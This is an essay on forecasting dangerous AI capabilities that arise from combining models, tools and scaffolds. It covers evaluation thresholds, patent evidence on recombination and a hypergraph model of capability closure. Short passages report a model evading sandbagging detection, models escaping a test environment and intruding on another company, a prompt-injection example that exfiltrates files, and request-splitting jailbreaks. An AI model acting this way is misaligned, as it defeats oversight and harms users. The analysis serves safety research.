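# Forecasting dangerous capabilities that come from combining existing AI components

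## Components, combinations and how dangerous capabilities are tested

In AI safety research, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes test for such capabilities, usually one model at a time and in a few standard set-ups. Users later connect the model to search engines, databases, other models and laboratory machines. Patent records suggest that most new technology combines existing parts, and a system made of harmless parts may be able to do something that nobody tested for. Forecasting dangerous capabilities of this kind means working out which combinations could produce them and how soon.

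A harmless example shows how combined components can do what none of them can do alone. Suppose a librarian wants to know whether opening late on Thursdays brought in more readers under twenty-five. A language model can interpret the question and write a database query, but it has no access to the library's loan records, so alone it can only explain how to find out or make up a number. A code runner (a program that executes other programs and returns their output) can't write the query. The lending database holds ten years of loans but returns nothing without a query. No pair of these components can answer the question either. The model and the database have no way to run the query, the model and the runner have no data, and the runner and the database have no query. With all three, the model writes a query, the runner sends it to the database and returns the counts, and the model answers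 in plain English. If a fifth of the records lack a date of birth, the model can rewrite the query to exclude them before answering.

### Components and combinations

A component is any separately available part of an AI system: a model, a tool, a dataset, a laboratory instrument, or the software that connects them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and other applications.

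A tool is a component that a model can use while it works. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which the US standards institute published after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by purpose. Some provide information, such as an internal database or an internet search. Others help with reasoning, such as a calculator or a memory store. The rest act on the world outside the model by running code, logging in to an account, making a phone call or moving a robotic arm.

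The scaffold is the program around a model that plans its steps, calls tools, stores memory and passes work between copies of the model. In the library, it is a short script that hands the question to the model, passes the query to the runner and returns the result. The librarian could do the same by copying and pasting, so the lack of a scaffold slows a patient person down but doesn't stop them. Bengio and colleagues count tools as part of the scaffolding, but keeping the two separate makes it possible to ask what each adds. An AI agent is a model with a scaffold and tools that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

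An agent skill is an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a further ability. The AI developer Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), using PDF forms as the example. Anthropic's model Claude could already understand a PDF but could do little to fill in a form. The example skill is a folder with a file of instructions, a second file about forms, and a script that extracts a form's fields. At start-up the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it opens the rest when a task needs it. An agent without a code runner could read the instructions but not use the script, so even this small component depends on another. Almost anyone can write a skill, because Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only an instruction file and makes scripts and reference documents optional.

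A combination is two or more components connected so that one uses what another produces or permits. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a system as a graph in which each module is a node and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *v* receives the output of *u*. The graph has no loops, which suits a fixed pipeline where a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. An agent that returns to the database until its query works has to be drawn with a new node for every turn. The graph is less suited to showing what a component permits. An account with the right to change loan records adds no text or data to the answer, but it determines what the rest of the system can do.

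How a system's parts are connected matters as much as the parts themselves. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of systems that combine AI components, represents a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* stands for the language models, *C* for the other components and *D* for the design that links them. If two systems have the same *L* and *C* but different *D*, a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

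### A dangerous capability evaluation, step by step

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm. The biological tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in September 2026, show the whole sequence of such an evaluation.

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm, how they might do it, and what now prevents them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an actor's existing expertise, money, materials and access to a ladder, and the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI can add rungs to the ladder, and a model's skill is dangerous when the added rungs remove a real constraint on reaching the gate.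 The same model may therefore be dangerous when used by a well-equipped laboratory but of little use to a novice. OpenAI's threat model for its "High" level concerns novices who want to create known biological threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that these novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

A test's scores cover only the risks in its threat model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, excludes attacks through compromised tools and the behaviour of agents over long tasks. These exclusions are a reasonable way to keep the test manageable, but a good *FUSE* result therefore provides no evidence about either risk.

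Next, testers give the model a set of tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, rather than asking it to make a pathogen. OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work, including 322 virology problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and 156 questions about errors that experts had deliberately added to their own unpublished procedures.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model through prompts, tools, scaffolds or training. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes equipping the model with scaffolding so that the tests also cover systems that others will probably build with it. The reviewers gave that passage half marks because it states an intention but does not show that the effort would match an attacker's. Because of elicitation, a "model evaluation"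 often already tests a combination of components. In one of OpenAI's protein design tests, for example, Astra had a Python environment, web search, 5,000 labelled sequences and numerical descriptions of proteins from a second, specialised model, so the result reflects the whole combination.

The evaluators then compute a score and compare it with a threshold. OpenAI uses two kinds of threshold. The first is a written definition, which places a model at the High level if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. The second is a number for each task set, which OpenAI calls indicative and derives mostly from the scores of human experts. OpenAI also reports a version of each score that counts refusals as successes, because a model that declines to answer may well know the answer.

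| Task set | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published protocols, open-ended (108) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice (60) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above threshold, but only two would be on the unadjusted scores. It used judgement rather than a formula to relate these numbers to the sentence about novices. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, and it added that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion.

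The last step is the release decision, and a developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability for Astra. One way to meet that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing. Because the training data might have included those problems, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws and brought in experts to assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system. It concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, delayed parts of its development and release, and strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra in early September, with its most advanced cyber functions available only to a small group of testers.

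### Why a low score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts the evaluator used. Let *v*(*s*) be the model's score in set-up *s*, *T* the set-ups the evaluator tried, and *S* all the set-ups that anyone could build. The evaluator can report at most the largest *v*(*s*) in *T*. Since *S* contains *T*, the largest *v*(*s*) in *S* is at least as high, and the test does not limit how much higher it could be. *S* also grows after release, as other people publish new tools and skills, while the model stays the same.

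A new scaffold can greatly raise a model's score on a test without any change to the model's weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a new scaffold from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The original 5% score was therefore far below what the model could do.

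In notes on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound of capabilities". OpenAI's Astra system card, from the following month, describes its evaluations as a lower bound that longer runs, further training or other scaffolds could exceed. The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound applies only to reasoning effort, since maximizing that setting leaves every other component unchanged.

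A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do this in adversarial tests, the model escaped detection.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. For misuse by people, they allow a weaker but more practical standard. A low score can support a claim of safety if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting the model to do dangerous work. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Combinations make it harder to meet, because an attacker can wait for components released after the test.

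A test score can still overstate real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that systems often do better in controlled tests than in practical use, partly because training data may contain the test questions and partly because real tasks are messier. A score is a lower bound on what the model can do with tasks like those in the test, but not on the harm it would cause.

### Ability, willingness and access

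Adding a component can change what a system is able to do, what it is willing to do, or what it has access to. (Willingness here means how often the system does something it is able to do, whether asked or unprompted, and implies nothing about an inner life.) In the library, each of these changes can be made without changing the model. A statistics package adds ability by letting the system separate the effect of late opening from that of the school holidays. An instruction never to report on individual readers reduces willingness. Permission to edit the database, which the system could previously only read, adds access, so a faulty query could now wipe out ten years of loan records.

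Published results often mix the three. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, the 63.33% score reflects both ability and willingness to answer. The 90.00% score is a crude attempt to remove willingness, because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. In its Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI separates the two more cleanly by using a version of the model without refusal training where refusals would interfere. Without such a step, a more capable model can appear less capable because it refuses more. Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it also refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In the August update, OpenAI also measured capability at maximum reasoning effort and safety behaviour at the lowest settings, so the two sets of results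 describe slightly different systems.

Combining components can make a model more likely to help with a harmful task without making it more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps. A scaffold or a second model can break up the request instead, so that the first model receives only steps that look harmless.

Statements about what an AI system can do often mention access only in a subordinate clause. OpenAI's statement that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws begins "with the right tools and access", and the claim depends heavily on that condition. NIST's workshop paper separates tools that can only read from tools that can also write, and trusted environments from untrusted ones such as the open internet. A coding agent confined to a trusted repository and an agent operating a computer on the open internet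 may run on the same model but have very different consequences if something goes wrong.

A sufficiently able system can also gain access that it was not given, so a list of its permissions describes only the access it starts with. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

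Willingness, access and ability also call for different remedies. Refusal training acts on willingness, but a user can get round it by switching to another model. Permissions act on access. Ability is the hardest to take back once the components are public. If a score jumps when someone adds a component, the jump alone doesn't show which of the three changed. Testers have to hold two of them fixed to find out.

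### From the parts to the whole

Even if a model, a scaffold and a set of tools have each passed a test, very little follows logically about the system made from them. Testing the parts separately doesn't show how one part works on another's output, and in the library every part and every pair fails at a task that the three together complete. Inferring that the whole is safe because its parts are safe requires a further premise about how the parts interact, and that premise needs its own evidence. Safety engineers have long worked on this problem in other fields. Systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding hazards, looks for accidents that arise from interactions between parts, people and surroundings, including accidents in which no single component fails.

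Many combinations of components will add no capability, and some will do worse than their best component alone. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) gives cases in which systems built from several models, one of them GPT-4, fail because the models do not coordinate, and it describes aligning such systems as an open problem. How much we can conclude about a combined system when each component passes its test depends on how often combinations reach a dangerous capability that their components lack, how large the jump is when they do, and whether anyone can tell beforehand which combinations will.

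## What the history of invention shows about combining existing parts

Inventors have combined existing parts for centuries and have left a much longer record than AI developers have. The United States has granted patents since 1790, and its patent office labels each one with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Researchers have used these codes to estimate how often an invention joins existing parts in a new way (recombination) and how often it introduces a new part (origination). Their results help show how much can come from old parts and what usually has to exist before a complicated combination works, but they can't give the probability that a particular set of AI components is dangerous.

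### Two centuries of patents

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) treated each US patent from 1790 to 2010 as a set of codes. Every patent has at least one code, and most have several. The patent office has about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for example, belongs to the class for superconductors and covers their use above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices.

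The method is to count patents, codes and combinations as they accumulate. A combination here is the exact set of codes on a patent, so a single code counts as one, and adding a code to an old set makes a new combination. Suppose the first patent has code A, the second and third each have A and B, the fourth has C, D and E, and the fifth has only E. There are then five patents, five distinct codes and four combinations, since the third patent repeats the second.

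Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870, patents, codes and combinations grew in a similar way. New codes then became much rarer, while new combinations kept appearing at the same rate, about 0.6 for every new patent. The other 40% of patents reused an earlier patent's set of codes. American inventors thus kept producing new combinations for 140 years from a stock of codes that grew very slowly.

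Inventors used only a tiny share of the possible combinations. With 161,000 codes, there are about 13 billion possible pairs and 700 trillion possible triples. At 0.6 new combinations per patent, ten million patents would use six million combinations, counting all sizes. Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and actual combinations has widened over time, because the average number of codes per patent has risen.

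Many of the missing combinations would be useless, and Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush. They also suggest that training, professions and markets keep inventors to familiar kinds of work. Inventors don't choose combinations at random. 40% of patents reuse an old combination, whereas random choice would have repeated one about once in 10,000 tries when there were 10,000 codes. Inventors also tend to combine closely related technologies. About half of today's patents with several codes draw all of them from a single class, and the famous patent on recombinant DNA took 20 of its 24 codes from one class.

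Nobody could test every possible combination of AI components, but far fewer are worth testing. If AI developers behave like inventors, most of what they build will use a few popular kinds of combination, and a dangerous combination of another kind could go untried for a long time.

### How simple parts lead to complicated ones

Patents show that inventors combine old parts, but they are less useful for studying how complicated combinations come about. Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, using logic circuits as the technologies. A logic circuit turns one set of ones and zeros into another, so a computer can check exactly what each circuit does.

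The simulation starts with a single component, usually a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It also has a list of needs, which are useful functions such as adding or comparing two numbers. At each step, the program picks up to 12 existing components at random, wires them together in various ways and compares the results with the list. If a new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job with fewer parts, the program keeps it as a single component for later use.

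In the standard version, 250,000 steps produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. Arthur and Polak then shortened the list of needs to those that would help with building adders, and an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. Pure chance could not have produced it, because the number of functions that a circuit with the adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs could compute has more than 177,000 digits, and only one of those functions is 8-bit addition.

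Arthur and Polak next removed one intermediate need, the full adder. A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column, which is the step people repeat when they add long numbers on paper. A chain of full adders can add numbers of any length. Without this need, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The same gates were available, but the program no longer kept a full adder for its own sake. As a rough measure of how much harder a 2-bit adder is to find directly, there are 65,536 possible functions with a full adder's three inputs and two outputs, but about 280 trillion with a 2-bit adder's four inputs and three outputs.

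Even with the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, because partial solutions to one problem also helped with the other. But the intermediate needs had to be related to the final one. When Arthur and Polak replaced these needs with random functions of the same size, the search did worse.

Progress also came in bursts, separated by long periods in which little happened, according to *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology*. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with adders for two, three and four bits soon after. One new component can therefore make several capabilities possible almost at once, and a steady trend beforehand gives little warning of them.

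Complicated combinations develop from simpler ones that are already useful. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. People may likewise build every component of a dangerous AI system for harmless reasons. Programmers want tools that find flaws in code, and office workers want agents that can keep track of a long task, so both will improve whether or not anyone wants to break into a network. Forecasters can watch for these intermediate components, which usually appear before the dangerous combination.

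Two features of the simulation limit that lesson. The program could only build circuits from copies of its starting gate, so the results are no evidence that combining existing parts matters more than inventing new ones in the real world. Arthur and Polak also acknowledge that the program wired circuits together at random, whereas engineers usually have a design in mind. An attacker who knows the goal can build a missing intermediate part on purpose, even if nobody else has a use for it.

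### When trials become the limit

If so many combinations remain unused, a shortage of possibilities can't be holding invention back. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the crosses plant breeders make between existing varieties. Its main conclusion is that growth ultimately depends less on generating new ideas than on turning the many possible ideas into usable form.

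The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs yield a useful new idea. Testing them all adds 49 ideas, for a total of 149. These make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and in the round after that there are 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for about 21 million tests a year. Within a single round, therefore, the limit on progress shifts from the number of ideas to the capacity to test them. More ideas speed up progress until that point, but afterwards only more tests, cheaper tests or a better choice of what to test will help.

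AI could help with that choice. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) describes AI as a way to find valuable combinations among a huge number of mostly worthless ones. One example is Atomwise, which predicts which molecules are worth investigating as drugs. But even with such predictions, no one could check every combination. Clancy points out that just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations of all sizes as there are atoms in the observable universe.

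Having more combinations doesn't necessarily make the best one much better. Jones (2022), *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models an economy that uses only the best recipe found so far. Safety testers care about a similar quantity, the highest score that any set-up can reach. With *N* ingredients, each either included or left out, there are 2^*N* recipes. If the quality of each recipe is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(−*θx*), the best of *K* draws is roughly (log *K*)/*θ*. For *K* = 2^*N*, this is *N*(log 2)/*θ*, so doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality of the best one.

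The result is very different if extreme outcomes are more common. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* is *x*^(−*β*), and the best of *K* draws grows like *K*^(1/*β*). Since *N* ingredients give 2^*N* recipes, the best recipe improves exponentially as ingredients are added. The number of combinations is therefore little help in predicting how capable the best system will be unless one also knows how often extreme results occur. Real combinations also aren't independent draws, because those that share a strong component tend to do well together.

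### Unfamiliar combinations

Unfamiliar combinations are less useful on average, but their usefulness varies more. Fleming (2001) found this in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* by modelling the average and spread of patent citations, which he used as a measure of usefulness.

For safety, the spread of scores may matter more than the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar combinations, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. The typical unfamiliar combination scores lower, but about 4% of unfamiliar combinations score above 3, compared with 0.13% of familiar ones. A tester who tried ten unfamiliar combinations would find none above 3 about two-thirds of the time, and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

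Science shows a related pattern. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million research articles. For every pair of works in an article's reference list, it recorded the journals they came from, then compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* was cited alongside *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* much less often.

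The researchers rated each article on two measures. An article was conventional if its median journal pair was more common than that of most other articles. It contained unusual pairs if the pair at the tenth percentile, near the least common end of its list, occurred less often than chance would predict. They defined a hit as an article in the top 5% by citations over eight years. For articles from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 articles was as follows:

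| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful group of articles combined mostly familiar work with a few unusual pairs, and it made up only 6.7% of the total. Teams of three or more included unusual pairs in 49.7% of their articles, compared with about 36% for single authors. The pattern held across most fields and several decades, but it is a correlation, and citations measure attention as well as quality. If it applies to AI, the combinations most worth testing would be standard set-ups with one unusual addition, rather than entirely unusual ones.

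Combinations within a single field can also be important. Kaplan and Vakili (2015) found in *The double-edged sword of recombination* that patents that open new topics come more often from narrow searches within one field, while economic value is associated with both broader recombination and novelty. According to a university news release, *Breakthroughs need in-depth knowledge, not just cross-collaboration* (2015), only 1% of the patents in their sample were both truly novel and economically useful, but these had the greatest long-term effect on later inventions. Predicting these patents is a separate problem, and Thomas Fink and colleagues have proposed a growth law that is relevant to it.

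### Recombination, origination and the limits of patents

Patents leave out nearly all failures. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials for the light bulb filament before finding one that worked, and the failed trials don't appear as patents. The figure of 0.6 is therefore the share of patents that contain a new combination, not the chance that a new combination will work. The figure could be the same whether that chance was one in ten or one in a million.

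Patent law also affects what enters the record, because an invention has to be new and non-obvious, which favours novel combinations. In *Risky recombinations*, Ferguson and Carnabuci deal with part of this problem by first estimating how the breadth of a combination affects an application's chance of approval, and then how it affects later citations. Approval doesn't guarantee that an invention is useful. According to IESE Insight, a business school publication, fewer than 10% of patents generate enough value to justify their cost.

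A more serious problem with applying this evidence to AI is that patents mostly cover parts of systems. US law limits a patent to one invention made of closely related technologies, so an inventor can patent components of an aeroplane but not the aeroplane itself. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a method of controlling one. The codes also list only the technologies that make an invention new, not everything it uses. A patent with a single code may combine many old parts, so the 77% figure probably understates how common combination is.

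Examiners use their judgement to decide whether existing codes can describe an invention or whether it needs a new one. When the office adds a code, it also applies it to older patents that used the same technology. This keeps the definitions consistent, but an apparently new technology can disappear from the count if someone later recognises an early version of it. By the late nineteenth century, the record already contained about 150,000 of today's 161,000 codes, so all the codes that first appear in the age of transistors, lasers and genetic engineering are among the remaining 7%. The count gives a code for a transformative technology the same weight as one for a minor mechanism, so a low rate of new codes doesn't mean that new parts had little effect.

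Researchers also disagree about whether recombination is becoming more common. Youn and colleagues found a constant rate of new combinations. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of patents with a novel combination rises from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. In *Measuring the relative importance of reusing, recombining and creating technologies*, Strumsky, Lobo and van der Leeuw (2011) separated four sources of novelty and found that reuse had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents. Since Strumsky and Lobo also worked on the study by Youn and colleagues, which used the same kind of codes, the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a new combination. Strumsky, Lobo and van der Leeuw agreed that original technologies play a very limited role, though they accept that some technologies appear with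 few antecedents and begin a new line of development.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) supports the main finding from patent codes without relying on examiners' judgement to define a part. It uses an algorithm to divide patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the small chemical structures that govern a molecule's properties. From 1990 to 2010, 79% of new drugs recombined existing groups, while 13% introduced a new group. But among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups received more citations and a stronger stock market response on average. A forecast based only on existing parts would therefore miss few inventions but could miss some of the most important ones.

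### How well the pattern fits AI

AI components are easier to combine than most physical parts. Language models read and write text, and so do many databases, search engines and programs, so the output of one component can often serve as the input of another. Shared formats reduce the work further. Linking ten models to a hundred tools would require a thousand connectors if every pairing needed its own, but only 110 with a common format, because each component would need just one.

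Trials also take less time and money. Edison had to build and test physical lamps, while a developer can replace one model with another in minutes and run the new system overnight. Arthur and Polak's 250,000 steps took about 20 hours of computer time because the program could check every circuit automatically. AI developers can work in a similar way when a computer can check the result, such as whether an agent got into a test network. Trials that depend on growing cells or deceiving real people remain slow and expensive.

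Models can also write the connecting code. In the library example, the scaffold was a short script, which a coding model could write, run and correct. People therefore no longer need to understand two components to connect them, which weakens a barrier that may have kept earlier inventors close to familiar combinations. It also relaxes Weitzman's limit, because the same technology supplies new parts and helps people try them.

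Other features of the historical pattern fit AI less well. A logic circuit always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model can make mistakes, and these accumulate over a series of steps. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it will complete ten steps correctly about 35% of the time. A stepping stone in AI therefore has to be reliable as well as available. A combination that fails today may start working after a modest improvement in one component.

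Improvements of that kind would hardly show up in patent codes, which distinguish types of technology but not better and worse versions of the same type. A much stronger language model might have the same code as a weak one, even though it could improve every system that uses it. The slow growth of new codes since 1870 is therefore poor evidence that AI progress will come mainly from recombination. New models and new combinations of old models can both produce large gains, and telling their effects apart requires experiments on AI systems.

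Patent data also can't show whether a combination does something that none of its parts could do, as the library system did. A patent with two codes might cover a device whose parts each do their usual job, or one that depends on how the parts interact.

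## When parts that are safe alone are unsafe together: a formal model

A mathematical model can define exactly when a combination does something that none of its parts could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes one, the capability hypergraph. The paper's central result is correct and has a very short proof. Several of the later theorems are wrong, including one that forecasters might want to use to list the capabilities a system is about to gain.

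### Capabilities, rules and closure

In this model, a capability is anything a system can do, such as looking up a customer or running a database query. The model represents each component by the capabilities it brings. Rules have the form "these capabilities together give those". An ordinary network diagram, with arrows from one point to another, can show that one capability leads to another, but not that two capabilities are both needed for a third. A hypergraph can show this because its arrows can start from several points at once.

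The set of all capabilities is *V*, and each rule is a pair (*S*, *T*), where *S* holds the inputs and *T* the outputs. If a system starts with the capabilities in *A*, its closure cl(*A*) is everything it can reach. Formally, cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and, for every rule, contains *T* whenever it contains all of *S*. Some capabilities form a forbidden set *F*, and *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them.

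To compute the closure, one starts with *A*, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the outputs, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The procedure always ends because the number of capabilities is finite and every round before the last adds at least one.

A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), describes a phone company's customer-service system with 12 capabilities. Two of them are forbidden: changing a customer's payment method and exporting account data in bulk. The system has six rules:

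| Rule | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand requests | Read billing history; browse service plans |
| 2 | Understand requests; look up customers | Read payment records |
| 3 | Read billing history; check credit eligibility | Apply credits |
| 4 | Browse service plans; check service eligibility | Start services |
| 5 | Look up customers | Log disputes; check credit eligibility; check service eligibility |
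| 6 | Read billing history; read payment records | Export account data in bulk (forbidden) |

Suppose a system starts with only two ordinary capabilities, understanding requests and looking up customers. In the first round, rules 1, 2 and 5 apply, so the system can also read billing history, browse service plans, read payment records, log disputes, and check eligibility for credits and services. In the second round, rules 3, 4 and 6 apply, so it can also apply credits, start services and export account data in bulk. A third round adds nothing, so the system ends with 11 of the 12 capabilities, including one of the forbidden ones.

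A faster version of the procedure keeps a count of missing inputs for each rule and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The count for rule 6 starts at two, falls to one when the system can read billing history, and reaches zero when it can also read payment records. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* inputs per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, which is 24 here. An ordinary computer could therefore handle a model with millions of rules.

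Spera's analysis of the phone company misses this result. Spera describes billing, service and payment agents that all start with these two capabilities, and classes each as safe on its own. Under the published rules, each agent reaches the forbidden export without the others. At one point Spera lists what the two starting capabilities can reach, including both inputs of rule 6, and still marks the system as safe. This mistake is easy to make when checking by eye, which is a good reason to have a computer run the procedure to the end.

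### Three capabilities and one rule

The central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. The proof needs only one rule, that capabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give a forbidden capability *f*. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't apply the rule, so its closure is just the capability it started with, and it is safe. A system with both can, so its closure is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} and it is unsafe.

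Two parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule needs more than one input. If every rule has a single input, any capability that the combined system reaches traces back, one step at a time, to a single starting capability. That starting capability came from one of the two parts, so that part could have reached the same result alone.

If a dangerous rule has three inputs, testing every pair isn't enough either. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, which proposes a defence for tool-using agents, gives a realistic example in which the inputs are untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's files to an attacker. Without the page, the agent never receives the instruction. Without private data it has nothing to send, and without an outside channel it has no way to send it. More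 generally, testing every combination of fewer than *k* capabilities can miss a rule with *k* inputs.

The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common. Better component design can fix the problem in some cases, although Spera concludes that it can't. In the three-capability example, banning *u*₁ from every component makes all combinations safe, because no rule produces *u*₁. But developers then lose a capability that is harmless by itself. Strict guarantees about components can be enough to keep combinations safe, and security researchers have spent decades looking for guarantees that don't sacrifice too much functionality.

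### An old problem in security and logic

These researchers encountered the problem in the 1980s while designing computer systems for users with different clearances. One standard, noninterference, requires that nothing a high-clearance user does can affect what a low-clearance user sees. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) considered what happens to such guarantees when people connect separate systems. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed that connecting systems that meet noninterference or some related standards doesn't always produce a system that meets them.

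A small adaptation of an example by Wittbold and Johnson (1990) shows how two programs can leak a secret that neither leaks alone. The first program picks a random bit *x*, sends it to the secret side, and receives a bit *y* in return. It then publishes 0 if *x* and *y* match and 1 if they differ. As long as *y* doesn't depend on *x*, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reveals nothing about the secret. The second program runs on the secret side and publishes nothing. It receives *x* and returns it unchanged if the secret bit is 0, or flipped if the secret bit is 1. Connecting the two programs makes the published bit equal to the secret bit.

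McCullough's answer was a stricter standard called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that connecting systems that meet this standard produces a system that also meets it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that ordinary noninterference also survives if there is no feedback between the systems, and they gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback. The proof for systems without feedback is of limited use for AI agents, which usually read the result of each tool call before choosing the next.

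The theorem is also old in logic. A rule such as "*p* and *q* together give *r*" is a Horn clause. In 1976, van Emden and Kowalski worked out the logic of drawing every possible conclusion from such clauses. Spera acknowledges this debt and that the mathematical observation isn't new, but presents the theorem as the first formal proof for systems of AI capabilities. The paper's reference list doesn't include McCullough. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language. Developers can therefore use existing database methods, for example to update only the conclusions that depend on a newly added tool.

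### Minimal unsafe sets

In this model, adding a capability never makes another one unreachable. If *B* is a subset of *A*, every rule that applies when a system starts with *B* also applies when it starts with *A*, so cl(*B*) is a subset of cl(*A*). Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, so showing that a set of ten capabilities is safe shows that all 1,024 of its subsets are. It also follows that any set containing an unsafe set is unsafe.

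A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Every unsafe system contains at least one such set. To find one, a tester can remove the capabilities one by one, putting each back only if removing it made the system safe. A search that removes half of the capabilities at a time can be faster.

With a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, checking a system is easy, because the system is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them. Spera gives two for the phone company: changing payment methods by itself, and the pair of billing history and payment records. By the published rules there are five. The other three are:

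- bulk export by itself
- understanding requests and reading payment records
- understanding requests and looking up customers

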